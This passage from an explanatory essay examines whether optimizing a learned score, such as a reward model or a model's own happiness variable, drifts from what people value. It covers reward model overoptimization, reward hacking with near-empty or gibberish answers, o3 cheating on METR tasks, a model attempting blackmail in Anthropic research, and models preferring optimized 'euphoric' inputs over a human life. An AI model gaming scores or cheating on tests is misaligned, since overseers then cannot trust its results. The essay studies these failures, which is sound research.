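These attacks use real pictures, and most concern errors on inputs close to familiar ones. They show that broad training hasn't removed the mismatch between what models use and what people see. They are weaker evidence of how the strongest current models would interpret a picture evolved from scratch, which a good model might well describe as colored noise.

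The main difference between a classifier and the AI in the argument is that the AI could check its answer against other knowledge. AlexNet has no such knowledge and no label for static. An AI with a world model that includes nerves, electrodes and unconsciousness has many other variables, and some of them would be correct about the wired body. The fooling-image experiments can't show that its happiness variable would be unaffected by them. Pixels are also unusually easy to search, because each can take any value independently of its neighbors, while an AI acting in the world has to reach a state by physical steps. Restricting the search doesn't necessarily make fooling harder, though. Nguyen and colleagues' drawing program could make only regular, structured pictures, yet against AlexNet it found high-scoring nonsense faster than the search that could set every pixel freely.

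The point about evidence does carry over. Networks with nearly the same results on ordinary pictures had very different concepts, and researchers found this only by deliberately searching for it. The finding held when the networks could answer "none of these" and when they had learned without labels, so it isn't just a quirk of classifiers. The mismatch was smaller in networks that model what things look like and in those whose training included human assumptions, though no network in these studies eliminated it.

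In each of these experiments, a separate algorithm, not the network itself, searched only for images that raised a number or matched a pattern of activity. People disagree about whether programs that draw convincing human faces count against the argument, partly because such a program makes a face without searching for the picture that scores highest as a face.

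## Evidence from language models and learned reward scores

Researchers studying image classifiers had to build special searches. Chatbot developers run a similar search as a normal part of training, by adjusting a language model until another network gives its answers high scores.

That network is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score outputs and then serves as a training target. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training adjusts the model until its numbers predict people's choices. The usual rule is

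P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. The scores have no upper limit, whereas a classifier's confidence cannot exceed 100%.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The other common way is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm makes the language model more likely to write answers like those the reward model scored highly. After many rounds, the language model may write answers unlike any that people compared. In the argument's terms, the reward score is A, a careful reader's verdict is H, and the answers that people compared are the familiar states.

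### Rising scores and falling quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimized against a learned reward score. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

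The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, the researchers needed a measure of how far optimization had gone, and they used KL divergence, a number that says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the answers the language model gives after optimization with those it gave before. If d is the square root of this number, and the gold score starts at zero, the two fitted formulas are:

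- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is how fast the gold score improves at the start, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at d = 2.5, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is about ln(n) − 1 when n is large. Reaching the peak therefore means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and reaching zero means choosing the best of about 200 billion. Simple selection would hardly ever get that far. Reinforcement learning can, because it changes the language model instead of only selecting among its answers.

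Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. In the reinforcement-learning runs, one value of α fitted every proxy size, so larger proxies did better only because their β was smaller. More training comparisons also helped. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Under Attack* that larger reward models delay the decline without preventing it.

These curves are the clearest measurement of how the benefit of optimizing a learned score runs out, but the gold model is also a network. The curves show a small network diverging from the larger one it was trained to imitate, and nobody checked how reliable the gold model was on the unusual answers produced under the strongest optimization. If the gold model shared some of the proxy's mistakes, a human reader would have seen quality fall sooner.

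### The wedding parties

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, recounts a well-known anecdote about mild overoptimization that Janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Developers there had accidentally trained a language model too hard against a score for positive sentiment, and its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The stories usually led to the wedding in a sensible way, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

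The account is secondhand and has no numbers. Researchers mostly share such stories informally, so *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 of them from the people involved. In one, a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success.

If the wedding story is accurate, the sentiment score matched people's view of weddings as happy, and in the five-week worked example the wedding was also the best choice for the person. But the stories lost other things readers want, such as some connection to the prompt. The search stopped at a real example of happiness, perhaps because the model could still only write ordinary English.

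### Newer reward models

Since 2022, researchers have found that some faults of reward models have lessened. Earlier reward models tended to favor longer answers regardless of quality. Tiwari and colleagues tested two recent process reward models, which score each step of reasoning from 0 to 1. Rephrasing or padding a solution nearly always changed the score by less than 0.1.

The same two models, Skywork and Qwen, were much worse at detecting bad reasoning. When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's mostly stayed high.

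They then trained a small language model on hard competition mathematics, using only these scores as its reward. Competition problems have known answers, so the researchers could compare the scores with the truth instead of with a gold model. The average score rose above 0.9 while the share of correct answers stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the rise to style. Training against Skywork produced elaborate but wrong reasoning. Training against Qwen produced very short text that avoided errors by claiming almost nothing. This is probably because Qwen scores a solution by its worst step, so a solution with few steps has few chances to lose points.

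The language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and probably could not have solved many of these problems however it was trained. It was therefore easier to raise the score by changing the style of its answers than by improving its reasoning. With a stronger language model, more of the gain might have come from better reasoning.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for short strings of text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. On the Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, the search raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.35, so the larger model was much more resistant. On Qwen, the search lowered the score, yet this is the same model that reinforcement learning exploited with near-empty answers. As with the retrained ResNet-50, resistance to one kind of search is poor evidence of resistance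 to another.

### Nonsense that outscores good answers

All of these high-scoring answers are at least readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model would also give high scores to obvious nonsense. They took a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, and compared its scores for nonsense with its scores for GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

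The researchers ran two searches for nonsense texts with high reward scores. In one, about 98% of the texts scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, and in the other, all 800 did. The texts consisted of repeated fragments and words from different languages. On average, they scored at least 16 points higher than the GPT-5 answers. Under the usual rule for converting score gaps into predicted preferences, a 16-point gap corresponds to odds of about ten million to one that people would prefer the nonsense.

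The reward model gave random strings negative scores and never scored one above a GPT-5 answer. A developer who tested it on random strings would reasonably have concluded that it could tell sense from gibberish. Only the search found texts for which this was false.

The result supports premise 4, that the highest values of A lie disproportionately where A and H differ, more strongly than the fooling images did, because those could only tie with good photographs, whereas the nonsense beats good answers by a wide margin. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the nonsense with ordinary good answers, and an equally long search limited to sensible answers might also have found some with very high scores. They also left out the penalty that developers usually add to limit how far a model moves from its starting point, so a normal training run would be less likely to produce such nonsense.

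### The AI Wellbeing study

*AI Wellbeing*, a study released by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety in April 2026, applied this kind of search to something closer to happiness, in the AI itself. The study is about functional wellbeing, the degree to which a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. This definition leaves open whether the model feels anything.

The researchers tested 56 models. They generated many kinds of conversations, such as a user sharing good news, a dull clerical task, or a jailbreak attempt, in which the user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules. They put two of these conversations into a model's input as if the model had taken part in them, then asked which had made it happier or less sad (Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*).

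From many such choices they calculated a score for each experience, with an average value μ and a spread σ. In the standard form of this method, the probability that the model picks experience 1 over experience 2 is

Φ((μ1 − μ2) / √(σ1² + σ2²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a score of +1.32 for creative work and +0.70 for coding. If each had a spread of 0.5, which is an invented figure, the model would choose creative work about 81% of the time.

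The researchers also found a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. A user's happy personal news scored highest, at +2.30. Tedious tasks scored −0.33, a user in crisis −1.34, and jailbreak attempts lowest, at −1.63. A kind person might rank most of these experiences the same way, but few people would find a jailbreak attempt worse than meeting someone in crisis. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walkthrough of the paper, notes the researchers' tentative explanation that safety training may have changed how models score such experiences as well as what they say about them.

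The researchers used other measures to check the paired choices. Models rated from 1 to 7 how happy a conversation had made them. They could also use a tool to end a conversation, and they did so more often in very negative ones. Across 42 models, the correlation between the ratings and the paired choices averaged 0.47, so one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. The agreement was stronger in larger models. In 12 models whose internals were available, the researchers used a simple formula to estimate the preferences from the network's internal activity. The formula predicted the model's choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the scores calculated from the choices themselves.

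#### What the optimized inputs look like

The researchers next searched for inputs that a model would prefer to anything else, which they called euphorics. They used reinforcement learning to find text. For images, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the model's preference score. A third type was numbers fed directly into the network in place of words.

The euphoric texts make sense to people. One lists sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, the smell of fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, and most people would agree that it describes a pleasant afternoon. But the Center for AI Safety reports that, in contrived settings, models chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

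The images look like static, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, or a blue Buddha in a garden with deer. For one model, the score of the image being adjusted started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5. When the researchers had models rank 30 images together with 644 text descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above at least 97% of the descriptions, including one of cancer being cured.

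The search raised only the paired-choice score, but other measures moved too, as the walkthrough reports:

| Measure | Without euphoric images | With euphoric images |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own happiness, 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Conversations without a clearly negative score | 79.3% | 96.3% |
| How often three models chose the euphoric option out of four | 25% expected by chance | 61%, 78% and 82% |

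The last row comes from a test in which a model chose repeatedly among four options that looked the same but led to different kinds of pictures. The model had to learn by trial which option led where, and over 100 rounds it kept returning to the one that led to the static. Euphoric images also made a model's open-ended writing more positive, and did not noticeably lower its results on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

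#### The limits the researchers state

The Center says that current AIs are not necessarily conscious and claims only that they behave robustly as though they have wellbeing. The lead researcher, Richard Ren, told Fortune that consciousness is "deeply uncertain and a very unsolved question". *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Ren and his colleagues also think training could explain the results. Developers reward models for responses that people find emotionally appropriate, so a model may simply have learned to sound distressed when a user attacks it and grateful when a user thanks it. Ren doubts that this explains everything, because models show some human-like habits that, as far as he knows, no laboratory trains into them, such as preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

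An image made for one model has little or no effect on another. Offering euphoric images as a reward also made models more willing to comply with unsafe requests, but the effect was usually below 5 percentage points. To check that their measures worked in both directions, the researchers made some images that lower wellbeing. They advise against scaling up that work, in case the models can suffer.

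### Did the image fool the score or change the state?

In this study, the preference score is A, and the state it is supposed to measure, how well things are going for the model, takes the place of H. Either the static raised the score without changing that state, or it changed the state and the score correctly reflected the change.

The images look like static, which suggests that their high scores are errors. The researchers made them the way others make adversarial examples for classifiers, and the models misdescribed what was in them. A model that mistakes static for a garden full of kittens will prefer the image, rate it highly and write cheerfully about it, so all three results could follow from one mistake about a picture. The measures that moved together are also less independent than they seem, because asking which experience made a model happier is nearly the same as asking how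 happy an experience made it. An image that raises one measure is therefore likely to raise the other. And since the images fail on other models, they probably exploit the quirks of a single network instead of patterns that pictures of pleasant things share.

Williams argues more generally that tests of this kind do not distinguish a state that is pleasant or unpleasant for the model from related states, such as having a preference, making a value judgement, or playing a role. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, similarly told Fortune that the model may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel. Research at Anthropic on a different model makes this a serious possibility. Williams recounts that the researchers found internal patterns that represent emotions such as fear and joy and affect what the model does. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more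 likely to attempt blackmail. But the model used the same patterns for its own character, for the user, and for people in stories. A pattern that represents joy may therefore become active when the model reads about somebody else's joy.

The slot-machine test is the best evidence that more than a rating changed, because the model was not asked about happiness and learned from experience to return to the image. The unchanged results on mathematics and coding also show that the static did not simply confuse the model. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that models have internal welfare states, which can be tested for and affect how safely a model behaves. It cites an internal pattern, found in 25 models, that responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. If models do have such states, an image could plausibly change one.

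Part of the disagreement is over the definition of functional wellbeing. If it is just the degree to which a model behaves as though things are good for it, then the static raised it, because the behavior changed. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* uses a stricter definition, on which a model's behavior has to track how well things are going relative to its goals. An intervention should shift several signs of welfare together and leave intact the model's ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing. The euphoric images meet the first condition at least partly. They may well fail the second, since the share of conversations that a model rated as clearly bad fell from about 21% to 4% when it was shown static, though the conversations themselves had not improved.

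In ordinary conversations the two definitions mostly agree, because a model behaves as though things are going well when they are. They diverge when someone optimizes the input, as life satisfaction and positive emotion do in Alexander's comparison of Finns and Costa Ricans.

The evidence favors the modest view that the static changed some internal state of the models that affects several kinds of output, including choices. The study does not show that this state is wellbeing in the stricter sense, and the models' mistaken descriptions of the images explain much of the results. It would help to know whether the effect lasts after the image is removed, or persists when the model knows that the image is static.

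### Weak scorers and diverging concepts

A scoring model can go wrong because it is poor, in which case a better one would fix the problem. It can also go wrong because its concept matches the human one on familiar material but not on the outputs a search finds by maximizing the score. Checking whether the score was already wrong on ordinary cases, and whether a larger model of the same kind still fails, helps distinguish the two causes.

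By this test the process reward models are mostly weak scorers. Qwen gave high marks to solutions of the wrong problem before any optimization, and the larger Skywork model resisted a search that easily fooled the smaller one. The curves Gao and his co-authors measured lie in between. Their smallest proxies were very weak, but the gold score still rose and then fell for the larger ones, which had learned the gold model's preferences much better. Since the gold model was also a network, their experiment can't show how any proxy differed from people.

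The gibberish result is the clearest case of divergence. The reward model was the best of its kind on ordinary answers and gave low scores to random strings, yet it ranked the nonsense far above good answers. The network probably contains the knowledge needed to recognize the nonsense, because developers build such reward models from language models that can recognize gibberish when asked, but the score doesn't use that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction between knowing a concept and acting on it. If the knowledge is there, the failure may be easier to repair than one in which no part of the network has the right concept.

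The wedding parties fit neither description, because the model's idea of positive text was close to the human one. The developers mistakenly rewarded only that.

The wellbeing study shows two kinds of gap between models and people. The euphoric images, like the fooling images, show a large gap between what a model responds to and what a person sees. The euphoric texts show a difference in ranking, since people understand them but would still put a cure for cancer or a human life first. However, a model asked to compare experiences may not be judging which outcome is better for the world. Neither gap shows that an AI's concept of *people's* happiness goes wrong, because nobody in the study optimized that.

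In nearly all of these experiments, researchers or a training algorithm ran the search, and the scoring model only scored the candidates. The exception is the slot-machine test, where the model itself kept choosing the image of static, though only after researchers had made the image and offered it as one of four options.

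## Whether an AI would seek the states that score highest

The reward model in the gibberish experiment scored nonsense above good answers, but this did no harm until researchers searched for the nonsense. Premise 3 assumes that an AI will do this kind of search itself, by considering a range of states that includes extreme ones and choosing among them by their value of A. An AI that never searches this way could have a badly flawed variable for happiness and still treat people well. Much of the debate about whether a capable AI would search this way has used computer-generated faces as an example.

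### The argument from faces

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the claim that human values are fragile, which is used to argue that superhuman AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky had supported the claim with an earlier version of the endlessly repeated best day, in which the AI lacks only the human dislike of boredom. Grace answers that this example only shows what happens when a component of value drops to zero. She argues that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but networks that learn from photographs of faces don't leave out noses. When she looked at a website of computer-generated faces, almost none had anything obviously wrong with them.

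A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to what people planned to do when Yudkowsky made his argument in 2009. Neural networks have since learned what faces look like better than people can describe them, and she thinks an AI that learned her values that well might carry them out better than she does. She expects the remaining errors to be small shifts, such as valuing satisfaction slightly more relative to joy, and she can't think of one that would be a disaster. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its trainers want, since its real goals could be almost anything.

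On Twitter, Ronny Fernandez, who liked the essay, asked Nate Soares what he thought of it. Soares replied, in part, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that AIs can work out what a face is, but argued that the most facelike thing possible, by an AI's standards, does not look much like a face to people.

Several people objected that nobody runs a face generator that way. The closest one can come is to have the generator produce its most probable face, which is an ordinary one.

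### Sampling and maximizing

The website's faces came from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks that train together. The generator G turns a list z of random numbers into a picture G(z). The discriminator D estimates how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. D learns to tell photographs from G's pictures, and G learns to make pictures that D rates as likely to be real. To produce a face, the website draws a random z and shows G(z), without using D.

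This is sampling from a learned distribution. Setting every number in z to zero, which is the most probable input, also gives a normal face. Soares instead meant searching all possible pictures for the x that makes D(x) highest. Neither side ran that search, but the images that fooled AlexNet suggest the result would look nothing like a face.

G and D learned from the same photographs, so G's good pictures are weak evidence that D would give sensible scores to pictures found by a search. During training, D judged only photographs and G's attempts at them, and it kept learning as G improved. One commenter predicted that if developers froze D and kept training G, the faces would turn strange because G would start to exploit D's errors.

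Which operation matters depends on what people want from the system. A visitor to the website wants a typical face. Somebody who wants an excellent essay needs a judge that recognizes one and does not rate some piece of nonsense even higher. The essay to which a language model assigns the highest probability would be no use to them. According to another commenter, it is a single word, or one word repeated if the calculation corrects for length. People who ask an AI for a good plan also need a judge that does not rate nonsense above a good answer.

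Many image generators combine the two operations. They learn a distribution of realistic pictures and add a push toward pictures that score well, for example by matching a caption. In simplified form, the generator produces a picture x with probability proportional to p(x)·e^(λ·A(x)), where p is the learned distribution, A is the score and λ is the strength of the push. When λ is zero, the generator only samples from p, and as λ grows, it gets closer to maximizing A.

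The five weeks from the worked example, with the same probabilities as before, show how the push can go wrong.

| Strength of the push, λ | Chance of the wired body | Average true happiness, H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in a billion | 5.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.05% | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 99.3% | 0.05 |

A moderate λ makes the person happier, mostly by making the wedding more likely. Doubling λ makes the wired body almost certain. Someone who raised λ a little at a time, and saw happiness improve at each step, would get little warning of this change.

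People who defended the face analogy suggested that a future AI might plan with a generator of this kind, staying close to realistic plans. One acknowledged that when such planners are pushed harder toward high scores, their plans score higher but become less realistic. A critic replied that staying close to typical examples works for faces because a good face is a typical face. The critic argued that a very good future might be unlike anything in the past, in which case an AI that stays close to typical examples could not reach it.

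### Judging a face and judging a world

Fernandez also discussed the essay with Ege Erdil, who was less worried about AI than Grace but thought her arguments were weak. Erdil asked whether anyone would trust the face model's understanding of faces enough to let an arbitrarily powerful optimizer act on it. Fernandez answered that he would trust the model to draw a face even if the world depended on it. Erdil pointed out that the model had trained on exactly that task.

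Erdil's main objection was about rare errors. He guessed that one or two faces in a million would look badly wrong. On a website this does no harm, and the developers can retrain the model whenever they find a bad face. But if a single mistake can be catastrophic, a low average error does not limit the damage. In the worked example, the wired body barely changed the average error.

Fernandez then raised a difference between judging faces and judging worlds that both of them thought important. People can judge nearly every picture of a face correctly, so a picture that looks like a face to them almost always is one. They cannot judge whole worlds this reliably, just as they cannot always tell from camera footage whether the diamond is still in the vault. A world can look wonderful and be terrible, and an AI that learns from people's judgements will learn that mistake too. Somebody later objected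 that people also make mistakes about faces. They do, but they agree about faces far more than about good worlds.

Fernandez and Erdil also tried to measure the distance between two sets of values, which Grace calls d and expects to be small if training goes well. Fernandez suggested finding the best possible universe according to each set of values, then asking how much worse the second universe is than the first by the first set's standards. Erdil expected the distance to be very large even between himself and Fernandez, and Fernandez agreed. If they are right, it is unreasonable to expect a small d from an AI, because even two reasonable people don't have one. Grace would add that an AI whose values fall within the range of human variation would produce a future no worse than one decided by other people. But two people who get along well in ordinary life would be this far apart only if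 each could maximize over everything possible, so much of the distance seems to come from the maximizing. This makes premise 3 more important than the exact accuracy of A.

### Acting on a value without maximizing it

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent can pursue a value without searching for whatever scores highest on it. He was criticizing designs in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. Suppose the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. If the actor's only goal is a high score, it will look for the plan the grader scores highest, and a plan that exploits one of the grader's mistakes will score very well. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that an equally intelligent actor can't exploit, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

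For contrast, Turner describes a boy whose mother has somehow made him care about working hard. At school, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in math class, so he asks someone about a homework problem and walks off. He compares a few options by how well they serve his studies. He doesn't ask which of all conceivable school days would give him the strongest impression of hard work, and he has no reason to. Turner grants that someone could still fool the boy with false information, but the boy isn't looking for ways to fool himself.

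Turner thinks of values as influences on decisions that become active in particular circumstances. An AI that values diamonds might have a rule like "if a plan can easily include more diamonds, include them". Weakening or removing this rule would make the AI miss some opportunities to make diamonds, but would not produce a universe without them.

Suppose an AI of this kind looks after the person who has flu. It thinks of calling a doctor, making soup or inviting a friend over, and uses A to choose among them. Nothing prompts it to ask which physically possible state would make A largest. But considering only a few plans protects the person only if wiring her brain for pleasure isn't one of them. That idea appears in plenty of books, and an AI that has read them might well think of it. If A alone decides, the AI will then choose the wired body, which scores far higher than the soup. Other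 values that also influence the choice, such as respect for her wishes or an aversion to unnecessary surgery, could save her. Turner's picture allows for this influence, but premise 3 rules it out.

### Does the search come back?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that any AI useful enough to matter must produce strongly selected plans, however it thinks. If it considers only three plans, those can't be random, so one has to ask how they were selected. He also doubted that instilling a value is easier than building a good grader. For example, a slightly different child might value challenging work, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who mistake a picture of diamonds for diamonds will reward the AI for making pictures.

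He gave an example in which the search happens by accident. An AI with a fleet of diamond factories finds a way to save energy that leaves a few more impurities in the stones. Even a 0.001% saving is large at that scale, so the AI has a reason to ask how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, which amounts to searching for weak points in its concept of a diamond. A defender of Turner's view answered that an AI that really cares about diamonds would notice this danger. It might refuse to relax its standard today because it foresees that doing so repeatedly would leave it making something that isn't diamond.

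This answer works for the AI's own concept, but if the AI's concept of happiness already differs from ours, an AI that carefully guards it will preserve the difference. Shah and the defender eventually both thought it unclear which design is better, though the defender still leaned toward Turner's.

Grace makes a broader case against premise 3. She calls a system that pushes toward a goal without consistently maximizing anything a pseudo-agent. A thermostat is a very simple one. More elaborate versions might open windows, or even buy research companies, to keep the room at 68 degrees. She thinks a system of very many "if X, then Y" rules could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Every real system is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because exact maximization takes too much computation.

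Customer demand will partly determine whether developers build AI systems that act more like maximizers. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If strong maximizers tend to do things their users hate, users have a reason to buy systems that maximize less strongly. She adds that these systems may still be more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people who don't use them.

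Soares said in the same Twitter reply that narrow systems that don't optimize can exist but won't matter. One commenter gave as a reason that a system that imitates the plans in its training data can't do much better than the people who made them, and that going further takes something like reinforcement learning, which brings back the errors that come from optimizing a score. Another commenter said that a system has to plan using its own learned estimate of value when it can't copy an existing solution or practice thousands of times.

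An AI might also make itself more consistent. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes a person who ignores free money on Tuesdays because they don't care about money that day. On Wednesday they regret it and try to change the habit. Gillen argues that competent research needs at least some long-term goals, and that these give an AI a reason to merge or remove goals that apply only in certain contexts. He does not know how strong this incentive is.

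Grace doubts that such repairs reliably produce a sensible maximizer. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to rate them equally. But it still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She expects that most repairs would help, but she doesn't know.

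Pressure for better results will probably bring back some of the search, because people pay for solutions that nobody has thought of. But that pressure applies to particular tasks. A company that wants a faster chip has a reason to build an AI that searches very widely among chip designs, but not one that searches all possible futures for the one with the most happiness. Premise 3 is much more plausible for searches within a particular task than for searches over all possible futures.

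### What present systems do

Language models write by sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program draws one, usually favoring the likelier pieces. A single chatbot answer is therefore more like a face from the website than like the highest-scoring result of a search.

Best-of-n selection adds a mild form of search. A system that drew 1,000 times from the five weeks and kept the week with the highest A would almost always pick the wedding, and would have about a one in a million chance of picking the wired body. It would need about 700 million draws to have an even chance of picking the wired body.

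Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to raise a score, and the trained models then produce high-scoring outputs through ordinary sampling. This weakens the reply that nobody runs a generator to find the highest-scoring output, because the search happens during training. The small model that Tiwari and colleagues trained came to write near-empty answers in this way. As the commenter predicted, the same would have happened to the face generator if its developers had frozen the discriminator. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting new human judgements as a model changes and using them to update the reward model, just as continued training updates the discriminator.

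A trained model need not want a high score. Turner stresses that reward changes how a model thinks, and that training can leave a model with habits that earned reward without making reward its aim. For example, a model may write near-empty proofs because they earned reward in training, without having any interest in its score.

AI agents that work on long tasks come closer to satisfying premise 3. A coding agent proposes a change, runs the program, reads the result and tries again. This is a search, although the agent tries a limited number of options and a language model suggests each one. o3, the model that METR caught cheating in 2025, may have been pursuing a high score, or it may have picked up the habit of looking for the code that scores it. Either way, it abandoned the usual approach to the task when an unusual one scored better, without anyone doing the search for it.

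But the score was outside the model, and the trick took only a few lines of code. Premise 3 is about an AI that chooses by its own internal variable for something like happiness and can reach states far from anything familiar. The closest test so far is the slot-machine experiment, but there the researchers had already searched for the high-scoring states themselves.

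## Whether natural abstractions hold in extreme states

If A agreed with H in every state with a high A, an AI would do no harm by searching for those states, however hard it searched. According to premise 2, many variables match H on familiar states but differ from it elsewhere. The main objection to this premise is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the structure of the world leads many different learners to the same concepts. If happiness is one of those concepts, an AI would probably form it without anyone defining it, and badly wrong versions would be rare.

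### Trees and human values

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains natural abstractions using the example of a tree. The exact positions of a tree's many molecules have almost no effect on anything far away. Each molecule nudges the air around it, but the random motion of the air hides the effect before it reaches someone across a field. The information that does reach them is a short summary, such as the tree's height and species. A natural abstraction is a concept that keeps all the information relevant far away from the thing it describes, and that stays about the same however one defines "far away".

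A computer that simulated every molecule in a forest would not need the concept of a tree. The simulation would contain trees, but getting the computer to grow more of them would require a complicated rule for which molecules belong to a tree. Wentworth calls such a rule an embedding. Real networks can't track every molecule, so a good summary saves them a great deal of computation. In networks trained only to predict, researchers have found single neurons, or simple patterns across a few neurons, that respond to trees, so the embedding there is simple. This is true of networks with different designs and training data, and Wentworth infers that the concept comes from the world and not from the quirks of one network.

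Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction, as "tree" is, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Values would then be part of the summary that a good predictor of people already uses. Human values look like a poor candidate for a natural abstraction because evolution assembled them from many rules of thumb that happened to help people reproduce, but Wentworth answers that trees are just as messy inside.

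He attached probabilities to each part of the argument:

| Estimate | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|
| About 70% | A broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, ends up with a simple embedding of human values |
| 10–20% | Further training on human feedback makes an AI pursue those values, if the simple embedding exists |
| About 10% | The whole path works in the short term |
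| About 5% | The whole path works in the long term |

The second estimate is low because any data about what people want is only a proxy. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy for the AI to work out how people collected it, so that the easiest way to fit it is to use the AI's existing concept of human values. The data must also be good enough to pick out that concept, and he warns that there may be no data that meets both conditions. The noise must also be random, because predictable mistakes favor modeling the labelers, as in Demski's pier example. The long-term estimate is lower still because later AIs also have to be aligned, and Wentworth would rely on the first aligned AI to find a better method for them.

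These numbers don't measure the probability that the AI's concept matches the human one in extreme states. A simple embedding makes a concept easy to find inside a network, but a simple pattern can track happiness well across all ordinary text and still give the wired body a high score. Wentworth says that if this path works, the AI will have a basically correct model of human values. That claim is stronger than the claim that the embedding is simple, and it depends on how natural the concept is.

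### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for a single difference in belief that would explain most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to think in concepts alien to people. Wentworth wrote that if Yudkowsky were right, a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable, because nobody could reliably express an instruction or a value in the AI's terms. He put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at about 10–20%.

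Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since electrons are part of the natural world and the concept helps predict it. He expected less agreement between human and AI concepts about what one can do with things, and the least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own workings. In his example, a person finds something "easy to understand" if it takes little effort, but an AI may have nothing like effort and might instead sort problems by which kinds of method work on them.

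Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective. Examples in the discussion include happiness, sadness, pain, and people's wish to control their own futures. Someone contrasts these with the goal of a robot that minimizes the amount of blue in the universe, which refers to the robot itself only if the robot is blue. By this test, the diamond in the vault is a fairly safe concept, while happiness is one of the riskiest.

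A good reply is that an AI has to predict people in order to predict elections, markets or conversations. One commenter argued that an efficient model of people will contain their values as fairly explicit variables, but saw little reason for the AI's own goals to resemble those variables. Another pointed out that someone who met an intelligent alien species could probably learn what it values and finds easy to understand without sharing any of its feelings.

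Wentworth answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half later, agreeing that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as a person does. But he thought, without much confidence, that "easy for a *human* to understand" might be a natural concept for anything that predicts humans, even a very different mind. People could then use such concepts for alignment as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about those concepts or reason with them as people do. He also expected the first important uses of a strong AI to be hard science and engineering, which should need few reflective concepts.

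A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan 2025 Update* still counts love, humor and probably consciousness as exceptions to natural abstraction, because they depend on the kind of mind that has them. The commenter adds that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that depend on how human minds work.

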